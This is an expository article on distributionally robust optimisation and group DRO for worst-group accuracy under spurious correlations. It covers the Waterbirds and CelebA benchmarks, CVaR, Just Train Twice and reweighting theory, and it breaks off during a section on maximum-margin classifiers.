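# Distributionally robust optimisation, multi-task learning and failure on rare or atypical examples

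## Average accuracy, small groups and shared models

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for training machine-learning models to perform well in the worst case over a set of populations they might be used on, rather than just on average, as in ordinary training. Interest in DRO comes from a common failure in which a model with a high overall score is repeatedly wrong on a small part of its data. Multi-task models, which learn several tasks at once with shared parameters, can fail similarly when one task has few examples or little in common with the rest.

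### What an average leaves out

Training starts from n examples, each an input x with a label y, and a loss ℓ that measures how far the model's prediction is from the label. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method, looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Average accuracy counts every example equally, so each kind of example affects it in proportion to how often it appears. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset, which illustrates this. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Idrissi, Arjovsky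 and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the full counts but swap the land and water labels. The corrected counts are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, for a total of 4,795 images.

The average loss is then a weighted sum of the losses on these four kinds of image, with weights of roughly 0.73, 0.22, 0.04 and 0.01. A model that misclassifies all 56 waterbirds on land and nothing else still has an accuracy of 98.8%. Cutting the loss on landbirds on land by 0.01 lowers the average loss as much as cutting the loss on waterbirds on land by 0.62. A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training images.

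Real networks behave much like that rule, at least early on. After one pass through the data, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model had an average test accuracy of 93.8%, but only 6.7% on the kind of image it handled worst. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was classifying these birds by their background. After 300 passes the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. By then the model classified every training image correctly, including the 56, so their small weight in the average can't fully explain the low test accuracy on images of this kind. The model had fitted the 56 without learning enough from them to recognise others like them.

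### Groups, core features and spurious correlations

In this literature, a group is a subset of the data defined in advance, usually by combining the label with one other attribute of the input. The Waterbirds dataset, for example, has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. A minority group is one with few training examples, and it need not correspond to a demographic minority. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

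Combining the attribute with the label gives more complicated groups than using the attribute alone, but it can reveal errors that the simpler groups hide. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data that differ from their training data, illustrates this with a filter that detects abusive comments. The filter could be equally accurate on comments that mention two religions, yet wrongly flag harmless comments about one and let through abuse of the other. Measuring accuracy separately on the harmless and abusive comments about each religion exposes the difference.

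The background in Waterbirds has a spurious correlation with the label, meaning that it predicts the label in most of the training data but not in some groups. The bird's own shape and plumage are core features, which predict the label in every group. Average accuracy can be a poor guide to which of the two a model has learned. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy dataset of 1,000 points. Each point has a label, +1 or −1, and two numeric features, one core and one spurious. The core feature scatters around the label with variance 0.6. The spurious feature scatters around an attribute, also +1 or −1, with variance only 0.1, and the attribute equals the label for 900 of the points.

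A classifier that uses only the sign of the core number is right about 90% of the time in every group. A classifier that uses only the sign of the spurious number is also right about 90% of the time overall, but it gets nearly all of the 900 majority points right and nearly all of the other 100 wrong. The two therefore have almost the same average accuracy, but worst-group accuracy is near 90% for the first and near zero for the second. Linear models trained by ERM tend to give the spurious number more weight when it is less noisy than the core number, as it is here.

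### The four standard datasets

Most of the experimental evidence on worst-group accuracy comes from Waterbirds and three larger datasets.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The model predicts whether the person has blond hair, and the attribute is gender. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences. The model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". CivilComments contains online comments that crowdworkers rated as toxic or not, and the attributes record whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, including female, Muslim and Black. All four datasets remain in use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses all but MultiNLI, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious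 Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses all but CivilComments.

The accuracies below are for ordinary ERM. Those for CivilComments come from WILDS. The others come from Sagawa and colleagues, who trained their models until they fitted nearly all the training data.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | Waterbirds on land: 56 (1.2%) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
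| CelebA | 162,770 | Blond men: 1,387 (0.9%) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | Entailment with a negation word: 1,521 (0.7%) | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | Toxic comments that mention "other religions": 520 of 133,782 test comments (0.4%) | 92.2% | 56.0% |

The 16 groups in CivilComments (eight identities, toxic or not) overlap, since one comment can mention several identities, and many comments belong to no group. Researchers also use different versions of the dataset, so worst-group figures from different papers are not always comparable. Idrissi and colleagues, for instance, train group DRO on a coarse version with a single attribute, whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities.

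### Rare, hard, misleading or atypical

Papers on this subject often conflate four reasons why a model might fail on part of its data. Separating them is useful because they have different remedies.

Some groups are simply rare, but rarity alone need not lower accuracy. In FMoW, a WILDS dataset, models classify satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use. Africa and Oceania have the fewest images, yet on test images from the same years as the training data, ERM scored 69.1% and 69.9% there, against 58% to 61% in Asia, Europe and the Americas. On images from 2016 onwards, accuracy fell to 32.3% in Africa and 59.1% in Oceania, the lowest and highest of the five regions. The number of training images therefore could not have been used to predict which of the two was at risk.

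A group may be intrinsically hard rather than just rare. *GradTail* (2022), which proposes a way to reweight unusual examples, notes that more data of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty about a rare example, but no amount of data removes uncertainty that comes from noise in the example itself. One example of a hard group is in the WILDS dataset of wheat photographs, where the model must find the heads of the plants. Accuracy was only 49% and 35% on two photo sessions from Arizona, even after half of their images had been added to the training set, compared with an average of 63% over all sessions. The pictures had harsh contrast, and leaves hid some of the wheat.

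It is often impossible to tell how much of an accuracy gap between groups is due to one group being harder to classify. Annotators may disagree more about comments that mention some identities than others, which would make those labels noisier and limit the accuracy any model could reach. The natural check is to train a model on one group alone and measure its accuracy. In CivilComments, comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, which is too few for this check to work.

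A group may fail because a spurious correlation points the wrong way there. Blond men in CelebA are about 25 times as numerous as waterbirds on land, and the fully trained model still did worse on its worst group in CelebA than in Waterbirds. In the training data 24% of the women are blond and 2% of the men, so a male face is strong evidence against blond hair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write this effect into Bayes' theorem. They treat each input as a set of core features together with attributes a, and split the probability of a label into three factors:

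$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The factor with the core features stays the same between training and use. A misleading attribute causes errors through the middle factor. If the attribute goes with one label far more often in training than in use, the model becomes too confident in that label whenever the attribute is present. An attribute that is scarce but not misleading also acts through the middle factor, by lowering the model's confidence where the attribute appears. A scarce label acts through P(y).

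Researchers can disagree about how to classify a dataset even with definitions this precise. Sagawa and colleagues present MultiNLI as a case of spurious correlation, while Yang and colleagues class it as attribute imbalance. Idrissi and colleagues' counts show why both readings are possible. Of the pairs with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one. But only 7% of all pairs have a negation word, so a model gains little on average by using this correlation.

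An example can also be atypical without belonging to any named group. A pelican seen from behind, half hidden by reeds, is a waterbird on water. That group has more than a thousand members, so misclassifying this one would barely change worst-group accuracy. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) define atypical examples as rare but valid, meaning that they come from the same process as the rest of the data. This separates them from mislabelled examples and from inputs that do not belong in the data at all. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) contrast a lobster against a cluttered background, which a model should learn, with a crab labelled "lobster", which it should ignore. Both kinds of example keep a high loss during training, so loss alone does not distinguish them.

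There may be many such examples. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman modelled each class as a mixture of subpopulations, most of them so rare that a dataset holds one member or none. A model can get a rare subpopulation right only by memorising the one example it has. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of the data and compared, for each training image, how often models got it right with and without that image in their subset. For about 32% of the images the difference was at least 0.3, which they count as substantial memorisation. They also found 1,462 test images whose accuracy depended strongly on particular memorised training images, and 1,298 of these depended on just one. The 1,462 images make up under 3% of the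 test set, but no plausible list of named groups would have identified them.

### Several tasks in one model

A multi-task model shares some or all of its parameters across several tasks. Usually a shared body turns the input into features, and each task has its own small "head" that turns the features into an answer. *Minimax Multi-Task Learning and a Generalized Loss-Compositional Paradigm for MTL* (Mehta, Lee and Gray, 2012) gives the example of a company that predicts how listeners will rate songs, where each listener is a task. The company has only a few ratings from each listener, so it pools them all to learn one description of songs, then quickly fits a separate predictor for each listener.

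The standard objective in multi-task learning is also an average, taken over tasks, and it can likewise hide poor results on a few of them. *Balancing Average and Worst-Case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (Michel, Ruder and Yogatama, 2021) considers a language model with one task per language. If many of the languages are Indo-European, the average favours parameters that suit that family, even if they do worse on, say, Finnish. Weighting each language by the size of its data further disadvantages languages with little data. A common compromise is to raise the sizes to a power between 0.2 and 0.3, which reduces a thousandfold difference in data to a four- to eightfold difference in weight.

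Both Mehta and colleagues and Michel and colleagues propose to minimise the loss of the worst task. Written next to the worst-group problem, with P_g for the distribution of group g and ℓ_t for the loss on task t, the likeness is obvious:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \qquad\qquad \min_\theta \max_t \; \ell_t(\theta)$$

Group DRO, the main method for named groups, is designed to solve the problem on the left. In either problem, one can also imagine an opponent who picks the mixture of groups or tasks that the model will face. A weighted average of losses never exceeds the largest of them, so the opponent can do no better than to put all the weight on the group or task with the highest loss.

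The likeness between groups and tasks is limited. Groups share one kind of output and one loss function, so their losses are at least in the same units, while losses from different tasks may not be. If one task is to pick among five classes and another is to predict a price, which loss is larger depends partly on the scale chosen for each.

The other difference is that a multi-task system is normally told which task it has to do, so it can send the features to the right head. Mehta and colleagues build this into their objective, which requires the shared representation to serve every task but gives each task the best predictor available on top of it. A Waterbirds classifier can't have a separate head for waterbirds on land, because the group includes the label it has to predict, so one set of parameters has to serve all four groups. Michel and colleagues' language model falls somewhere in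 between, because its tasks all use the same kind of loss.

This raises two empirical questions. The first is whether training on the worst group protects that group at test time. Waterbirds already gives some reason for doubt, since a model that fits every training image has no badly fitted group left to improve and can still fail on new images. The second is whether sharing parameters helps or harms the rare cases. A task with few examples can use features learned from bigger tasks, but training on the bigger tasks also shifts the shared parameters to suit those tasks, which can raise the small task's loss. This effect is known as task interference. As late as 2023, Kulkarni and colleagues described the effect of multi-task learning on worst groups as "underexplored".

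## How group DRO and related methods work

The worst-group problem is a special case of a more general one. DRO starts from a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might face in use, known as the uncertainty set, and looks for the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$ is the model's expected loss on examples drawn from Q. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, this is the ordinary problem of minimising the average loss. A larger set protects against more kinds of change but usually lowers average performance. The methods in this family differ mainly in their choice of 𝒬.

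### Broad uncertainty sets

Much of the earlier work on DRO used a divergence ball, which contains every distribution Q within some distance ρ of the training distribution P. A common measure of distance is an f-divergence,

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\right)\right],$$

where q and p are the densities of Q and P, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The χ² divergence, for example, has f(t) = ½(t − 1)². The ratio q/p acts as a weight on each example. With n training examples, the imaginary opponent therefore hands out n weights that add up to one, and the radius ρ limits how far they can stray from 1/n each.

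Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure also used in finance, has a simpler rule that caps each example's weight at 1/(αn), where n is the number of examples and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. The opponent does best by giving the maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until the weights add up to 1, so the worst case is the average loss over the worst-fitted fraction α of the data. With ten examples and α = 0.2, the two worst examples get a weight of 0.5 each and the other eight get zero.

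χ² balls have a similar effect. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that for a family of divergences that includes χ², the worst-case loss equals

$$\inf_{\eta} \left\{ c \; \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[(\ell - \eta)_+^{\,k}\right]^{1/k} + \eta \right\},$$

where the subscript + turns negative values into zero and c grows with ρ. Only losses above the threshold η count. For the χ² divergence k is 2, so losses far above the threshold count disproportionately. Setting k = 1 and c = 1/α gives CVaR.

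These sets are useful because nobody has to name any groups. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, its average loss cannot exceed the CVaR at α, so a low CVaR guarantees a low average loss for every such group. Duchi and Namkoong illustrate this with the problem of estimating a single value from a mixture of populations. If 90% of the data scatter around 0 and 10% around 10, with equal noise, minimising the average squared error gives an estimate of 1, close to the majority. As α shrinks towards zero, the CVaR estimate moves to 5, which is equally far from both populations, even though the method has no information about which population each point came from.

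### Implausible worst cases

The drawback is that CVaR covers every subset of the given size, including many that would never occur as a test set. With α set to 1.2%, the share of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training data, CVaR is the average loss on the 56 images the model fits worst. These might be the waterbirds on land, or they might be blurred or mislabelled images from all four groups.

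Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, give an example in which the opponent picks the wrong points. The task is to fit a line through the origin. The right-hand side, where x lies between 0 and 1, has 85% of the points, with y equal to x plus a lot of noise. The other 15% are on the left, with y exactly equal to |x|. The line with the lowest average absolute error has slope 1. It misses the left-hand points by 1 on average, and the right-hand points by about 0.8, purely because of the noise. DRO fails to find a line that suits both sides, because the points with the highest losses are mostly on the right, where noise has moved them far from the line, and the opponent chooses those instead of the left-hand minority. Duchi and colleagues propose letting the opponent choose by x alone, which averages out the noise in y.

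Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a more basic problem with classification. Classifiers are usually judged at test time by their error rate, which treats all mistakes as equally bad, so the opponent can only put more weight on the mistakes as a whole. Under CVaR with α = 0.1, for example, classifiers that are wrong on 2% and 3% of examples have worst-case errors of 20% and 30%. The classifier with the lower average error therefore also has the lower worst-case error. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds for f-divergence balls in general, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%.

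Training normally uses a smoother loss than the error rate, so DRO can produce a different classifier from ERM. Hu and colleagues show that, for models with a single numerical output, any DRO solution is also a solution of ERM with a steeper loss. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers, but there is no particular reason why it should help a minority group. They attribute this problem to the opponent being able to set the weight of each example separately. They propose that the user sort the training data into groups, so that the opponent can change only the proportions of the groups.

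### The group DRO objective

Group DRO takes up this idea and drops the limit on how far the proportions can move. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the m group distributions:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \; : \; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

Write L_g(θ) for the expected loss on group g. The expected loss on a mixture is the weighted average of these, so the opponent again does best to put all the weight on the worst group:

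$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

If four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5, an equal mixture has a loss of 0.55, and the worst mixture, which contains only the fourth group, has a loss of 1.5. Minimising the worst-case loss over all mixtures is therefore the same as minimising the largest group loss. In practice, group DRO estimates each group's expected loss, L_g, using the average loss on that group's training examples.

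On Waterbirds the opponent now chooses only three numbers, since the four group proportions must add up to one. If it could weight each example freely, it would choose 4,794. But it can still vary the proportions widely, and can even choose a test set made up entirely of waterbirds on land, which is 86 times their training frequency.

Group DRO doesn't change the distribution inside each group, so it offers no special protection to atypical members of a large group, such as a half-hidden pelican on water. If one group consists largely of noise, its loss may stay the highest whatever the model does, and the objective then depends on that group alone. For such cases, *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) considers a cap on the weight of any one group. With 20 groups and a cap of 0.5, the objective is the average loss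 of the two worst groups.

### The training algorithm

The obvious way to minimise the worst group's loss is to find that group at each step and train on it. An earlier algorithm did roughly this, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group and changes the weights gradually. All the weights start at 1/m, and each step then goes as follows:

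1. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example (x, y) from it.
2. Multiply the weight of that group by exp(η_q ℓ(θ; x, y)), where the step size η_q sets how fast the weights move.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Update the parameters with a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight, where η_θ is the learning rate:

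$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \, \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a full-batch version, which uses the average loss of every group at every step. Take two groups with weights of 0.5 each, losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η_q = 0.5. The updated weights before rescaling are

$$0.5\,e^{0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.553, \qquad 0.5\,e^{0.5 \times 1.2} \approx 0.911.$$

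Dividing each by their sum, 1.464, gives new weights of about 0.38 and 0.62. The parameter update then uses 0.38 times the gradient of the first group's loss plus 0.62 times the gradient of the second's.

If the losses stayed the same, the ratio between the weights would grow by a factor of 1.65 at each step, and after ten steps the second group would have more than 99% of the weight. Normally, the second group's loss falls as its weight rises, and once it drops below the other group's loss, the weights begin to move back. Only the difference between the losses affects the weights, since adding the same amount to both losses changes nothing after the rescaling.

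Step 1 chooses every group with equal probability, so each image of a waterbird on land appears about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land, even before the weights q_g are applied. In their experiments, Sagawa and colleagues train on small batches rather than single examples, and the algorithm takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

### What the convergence guarantee covers

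Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss if the loss is convex in the parameters. This means that the loss at any point between two parameter settings never lies above the straight line joining their losses. After T steps, the expected gap between the worst-group loss achieved and the lowest possible one is at most

$$\frac{2m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{10\,(r^2 s^2 + b^2 \log m)},$$

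where r, s and b are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the slope of the loss and the loss itself. Halving the gap takes four times as many steps. If all three limits are 1, the formula guarantees a gap of 0.1 or less after about 153,000 steps with four groups, and after about 790,000 with eight.

The strong dependence on the number of groups comes partly from this algorithm. Soma and colleagues reduced the bound by a factor of about √m, mainly by drawing groups according to their current weights instead of equally often. They also proved that no algorithm can beat their best rate by more than a constant factor. Work on the convex case continues. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, prove a rate of √(log m / T) for networks of computers that train together, where T is the number of update rounds. Manoj and Patel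 (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, give a faster method for least-squares regression, with variants whose objectives lie between the average and the worst-group loss.

Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks generally do not, so the guarantee does not apply to the models in most group DRO experiments. For networks, Sagawa and colleagues rely on having observed that their algorithm behaves well in practice. Theory for the non-convex case is at an early stage. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026), for example, deals with a single neuron.

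Even when the loss is convex, the bound applies to the average of the parameters over all training steps, whereas practitioners usually keep the parameters from one chosen step. If the algorithm draws its examples from a fixed training set, the bound also covers only the worst-group loss on that set, which may be much lower than the worst-group loss on new data.

### Adjusting for group size

The gap between training and test loss tends to be larger for small groups, which are easier to overfit. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss before looking for the worst group:

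$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $\hat{L}_g$ is the average training loss of group g, n_g is its number of training examples, and C is a constant the user has to tune. With C = 2, the adjustment on Waterbirds is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Suppose their training losses are 0.10 and 0.30. Plain group DRO would prioritise the landbirds because their loss is higher. After the adjustment, the losses are 0.37 and 0.33, so the waterbirds would take priority.

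The added term does not depend on θ, so it changes only the weights of the groups, not the gradient of each group's loss. It would have no effect in ERM, since adding a constant to the average loss doesn't move the minimum. The formula is a rule of thumb based only on group size, so two groups of the same size get the same adjustment even if one is much noisier. If C is too high, training favours the small groups too much and performance on the large ones suffers.

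### When fixed weights would do as well

Since group DRO amounts to a weighted average whose weights keep changing, one might ask whether the right fixed weights would give the same model. With convex losses they can. Take a model with one parameter θ and two groups, with losses

$$L_1(\theta) = \theta^2, \qquad L_2(\theta) = (\theta - 1)^2 + 0.5.$$

The larger of the two groups' losses is lowest at θ = 0.75, where both are equal at about 0.56. Minimising a fixed weighted average gives the same answer if the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Equal weights give θ = 0.5, where the second group's loss is 0.75.

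Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights always exist if the loss is continuous and convex and the sets of allowed parameters and distributions are convex and compact (closed and bounded). Under these conditions it doesn't matter whether the model or the opponent moves first, so there is a worst-case mixture Q* on which the DRO solution has the lowest possible loss. The proportions of Q* are the weights. But finding Q* requires solving the DRO problem, or one equally hard. In the example, the weights 0.25 and 0.75 could not have been inferred from the group sizes.

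If the losses are not convex, there may be no such weights. The same paper gives a counterexample with two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The DRO solution θ* has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but any fixed weighting leads to θ₁ or θ₂ instead, and both have a worst-case loss of 1.0.

For example, suppose that the points have losses of 0 and 1 at θ₁, 1 and 0 at θ₂, and 0.6 each at θ*. Whatever the weights, one point has a weight of at least 0.5, so fitting that point perfectly gives a weighted loss of at most 0.5, compared with 0.6 at θ*. Minimising the weighted average therefore always fits one point at the expense of the other. This could not happen with convex losses, because both losses would be at most 0.5 halfway between θ₁ and θ₂.

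The counterexample shows that fixed weights can fall short of DRO, but only experiments can show how often they do so on real networks.

### Reweighting and subsampling

Group reweighting sets the weights once, before training, usually in inverse proportion to group size. On Waterbirds this gives each waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of each landbird on land. One can multiply the losses by these weights or, as both Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues do, sample examples so that every group is equally common in training. A batch of 128 images then contains 32 from each group on average. Group DRO with equal sampling draws examples in the same way but also multiplies the losses by weights that change during training. The difference matters when a large group is hard or a small one is easy, because reweighting ignores the losses.

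Subsampling reaches the same balance by randomly discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest, then training as usual on the rest. This leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA and 9,126 of the 206,175 examples in MultiNLI. In the reduced Waterbirds data, half the birds of each type are on land and half on water, so the background no longer predicts the label. Training is also much faster.

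Both methods have a version that balances only the classes. It requires no group labels but helps rare groups less directly. If a Waterbirds model trains on waterbirds and landbirds equally often, 95% of the waterbirds are still on water, so waterbirds on land make up only 2.5% of what it trains on.

### CVaR DRO and Just Train Twice

Two other methods use losses or errors to choose which examples to give more weight. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest losses. Computing this exactly would require the loss of every training example at every step. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead compute the losses in a small batch and take a gradient step on the average loss of the highest fraction α. With α = 0.1 and a batch of 100, each step uses the ten examples with the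 highest losses.

The worst tenth of a batch has, on average, a slightly lower loss than the worst tenth of the whole dataset, so this procedure underestimates the true objective. Levy and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn) for a batch of n. For convex losses, their best method for CVaR needs a number of gradients that does not depend on the size of the training set. The error bound is weak for very small groups. If α is 0.012, to match the smallest group in Waterbirds, the worst fraction of a batch of 128 contains only one or two images.

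Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, picks out difficult examples only once. It has two stages:

1. Train a model by ERM for a small number of passes through the data, and list the training examples that it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model by ERM on a dataset that contains each listed example λ times and every other example once.

The first stage relies on the pattern seen in Waterbirds, where a briefly trained model classifies birds largely by their background. Its list of mistakes should then include many of the waterbirds on land. If the first stage ran too long, the model would fit every training image and the list would be empty. On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and they made up 19.1% of it. These percentages imply that it held about 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land and roughly 257 images in total. With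 λ = 50, the share of waterbirds on land in the training data would rise from 1.2% to about 14%.

JTT and CVaR DRO both give extra weight to examples that a model fits badly. CVaR DRO reselects these examples at every step and ignores the others, while JTT uses a fixed set and still trains on the others, with less weight. Liu and colleagues found that JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell when they updated the set often. Both methods may also give extra weight to mislabelled examples, which tend to have high losses too.

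### Which methods need group labels

The methods differ in how much they require the user to know about the training examples.

| Method | What gains weight | When the weights change | Group labels for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Groups with high loss | At every step | Yes |
| Group reweighting | Small groups | Never | Yes |
| Group subsampling | Small groups, as the others shrink | Never | Yes |
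| Class balancing | Small classes | Never | No |
| CVaR DRO | Examples with the highest loss | At every step | No |
| JTT | Mistakes of the first model | Once, between the stages | No |

The last three still need group labels to choose the final model. Each method has settings to tune, such as α, λ, the regularisation strength and when to stop training. Liu and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues choose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate sample in which each example's group is known. Without those labels, one would normally choose by average accuracy, which can lead back to ERM, because CVaR DRO with α = 1 and JTT with λ = 1 are both ERM, and ERM often has the best average accuracy. When Liu and colleagues chose by average accuracy, they typically ended up with weaker regularisation and longer training, and worst-group accuracy dropped sharply.

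Labelling a validation set takes much less work than labelling the training data. The default validation sets for the four standard datasets are a tenth to a half the size of the training sets, and on Waterbirds JTT did about as well with 119 labelled validation images. But someone must still know which attribute to label, and the groups will not reflect a spurious correlation that no one has noticed.

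## Theory: why reweighting loses its effect when a model fits all its training data

A model with zero loss on every training example is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Losses cannot fall below zero, so no other model can have a lower average loss, a lower worst-group loss, or a lower loss under any other weighting of the examples. Once training reaches such a model, changing the weights has no effect, because every weight multiplies a loss of zero.

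An overparameterised model can fit every training example, usually in many ways. On Waterbirds, one solution might classify images by the bird, while another uses the background and memorises the 240 training images where the background is misleading. Weights could still help if they steered training towards the first kind of solution, but in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton found that they largely fail to do this. In networks trained without regularisation, the effect of the weights faded as training went on.

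Theorists explain this through implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach a particular solution among the many that fit the data.

### Why the weights drop out

The most general result is in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines generalised reweighting as any algorithm that, at each step t, gives example i a weight $q_i^{(t)}$, with the weights adding up to one, and takes a gradient step on the weighted average loss. This class includes ERM, where every weight is 1/n, as well as group reweighting, group DRO, CVaR DRO and the second stage of JTT.

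Their first theorem is about a linear model, f(x) = θ · x, with squared loss. It assumes the training inputs are linearly independent, meaning no input is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters converge to a point that depends on the data and the starting parameters but not on the weights given to the examples.

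The proof starts from the update rule, where η is the learning rate:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \left(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\right) x_i$$

Each update is a sum of multiples of the inputs, so it lies in their span, which is the set of all such sums. The example weights affect the size of the multiples, but parameters that start at zero stay in the span whatever the weights are.

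Only one point in the span of the training inputs fits all the data. If two points did, their difference would be a vector in the span whose dot product with every input is zero. That vector would be perpendicular to everything in the span, including itself, so it would have to be zero. Training that stays in the span and fits all the data therefore ends at that one point. If training starts outside the span, the same argument applies to the change in the parameters since the start.

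For example, take the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with targets 1 and −1. Every point in their span has the form (a, b, a + b). Fitting the two targets requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1, so a = 1 and b = −1, which gives the parameters (1, −1, 0). Other parameters, such as (0, −2, 1), also fit both examples, but gradient descent from zero can't reach them, whatever the example weights.

The weights affect the model's predictions early in training. With a learning rate of 0.5 and equal weights, the prediction for the second example, whose target is −1, is −0.94 after ten steps. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is only −0.30. After 100 steps, the predictions for both examples are within 0.001 of their targets in both runs.

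Zhai and colleagues also prove that the training loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and the weight of each example converges to a positive value. They checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached zero training loss, and the differences between the three models' parameters shrank to zero. The group weights in group DRO converged, as the proof requires.

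### Wide networks and weak penalties

Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, but each parameter of a very wide network moves so little during training that the output is close to a linear function of the parameter changes. The proof then carries over, with the gradient of the initial network's output on each example replacing the input. For fully connected networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues show that if a reweighted network and an ERM network start from the same parameters, their predictions end up within a distance of order $w^{-1/4}$, where $w$ is the width of the hidden layers.

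A penalty on large changes in the parameters could break the equivalence, because it stops the model from fitting the data exactly, and the best compromise between fit and penalty depends on the weights. But the penalty must be strong. If the training loss still falls below some small ε, a very wide network's predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε. In the digit experiment, a penalty strength of 0.1 did not change the outcome. With a strength of 10, the three methods ended at different parameters, and none reached zero training loss. This agrees with experiments in which group DRO helps under strong regularisation.

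### Logistic loss and the maximum margin

Classifiers are usually trained to minimise logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy. With labels of +1 and −1, the margin of an example is m = y f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. A linear classifier that gets every training example right can always lower its loss by scaling up its parameters θ, so they grow without limit during training. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of θ, not its scale.

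With linearly separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier fits perfectly, gradient descent on the unweighted loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{MM}} = \arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1} \; \min_i \; y_i \,(\theta \cdot x_i)$$

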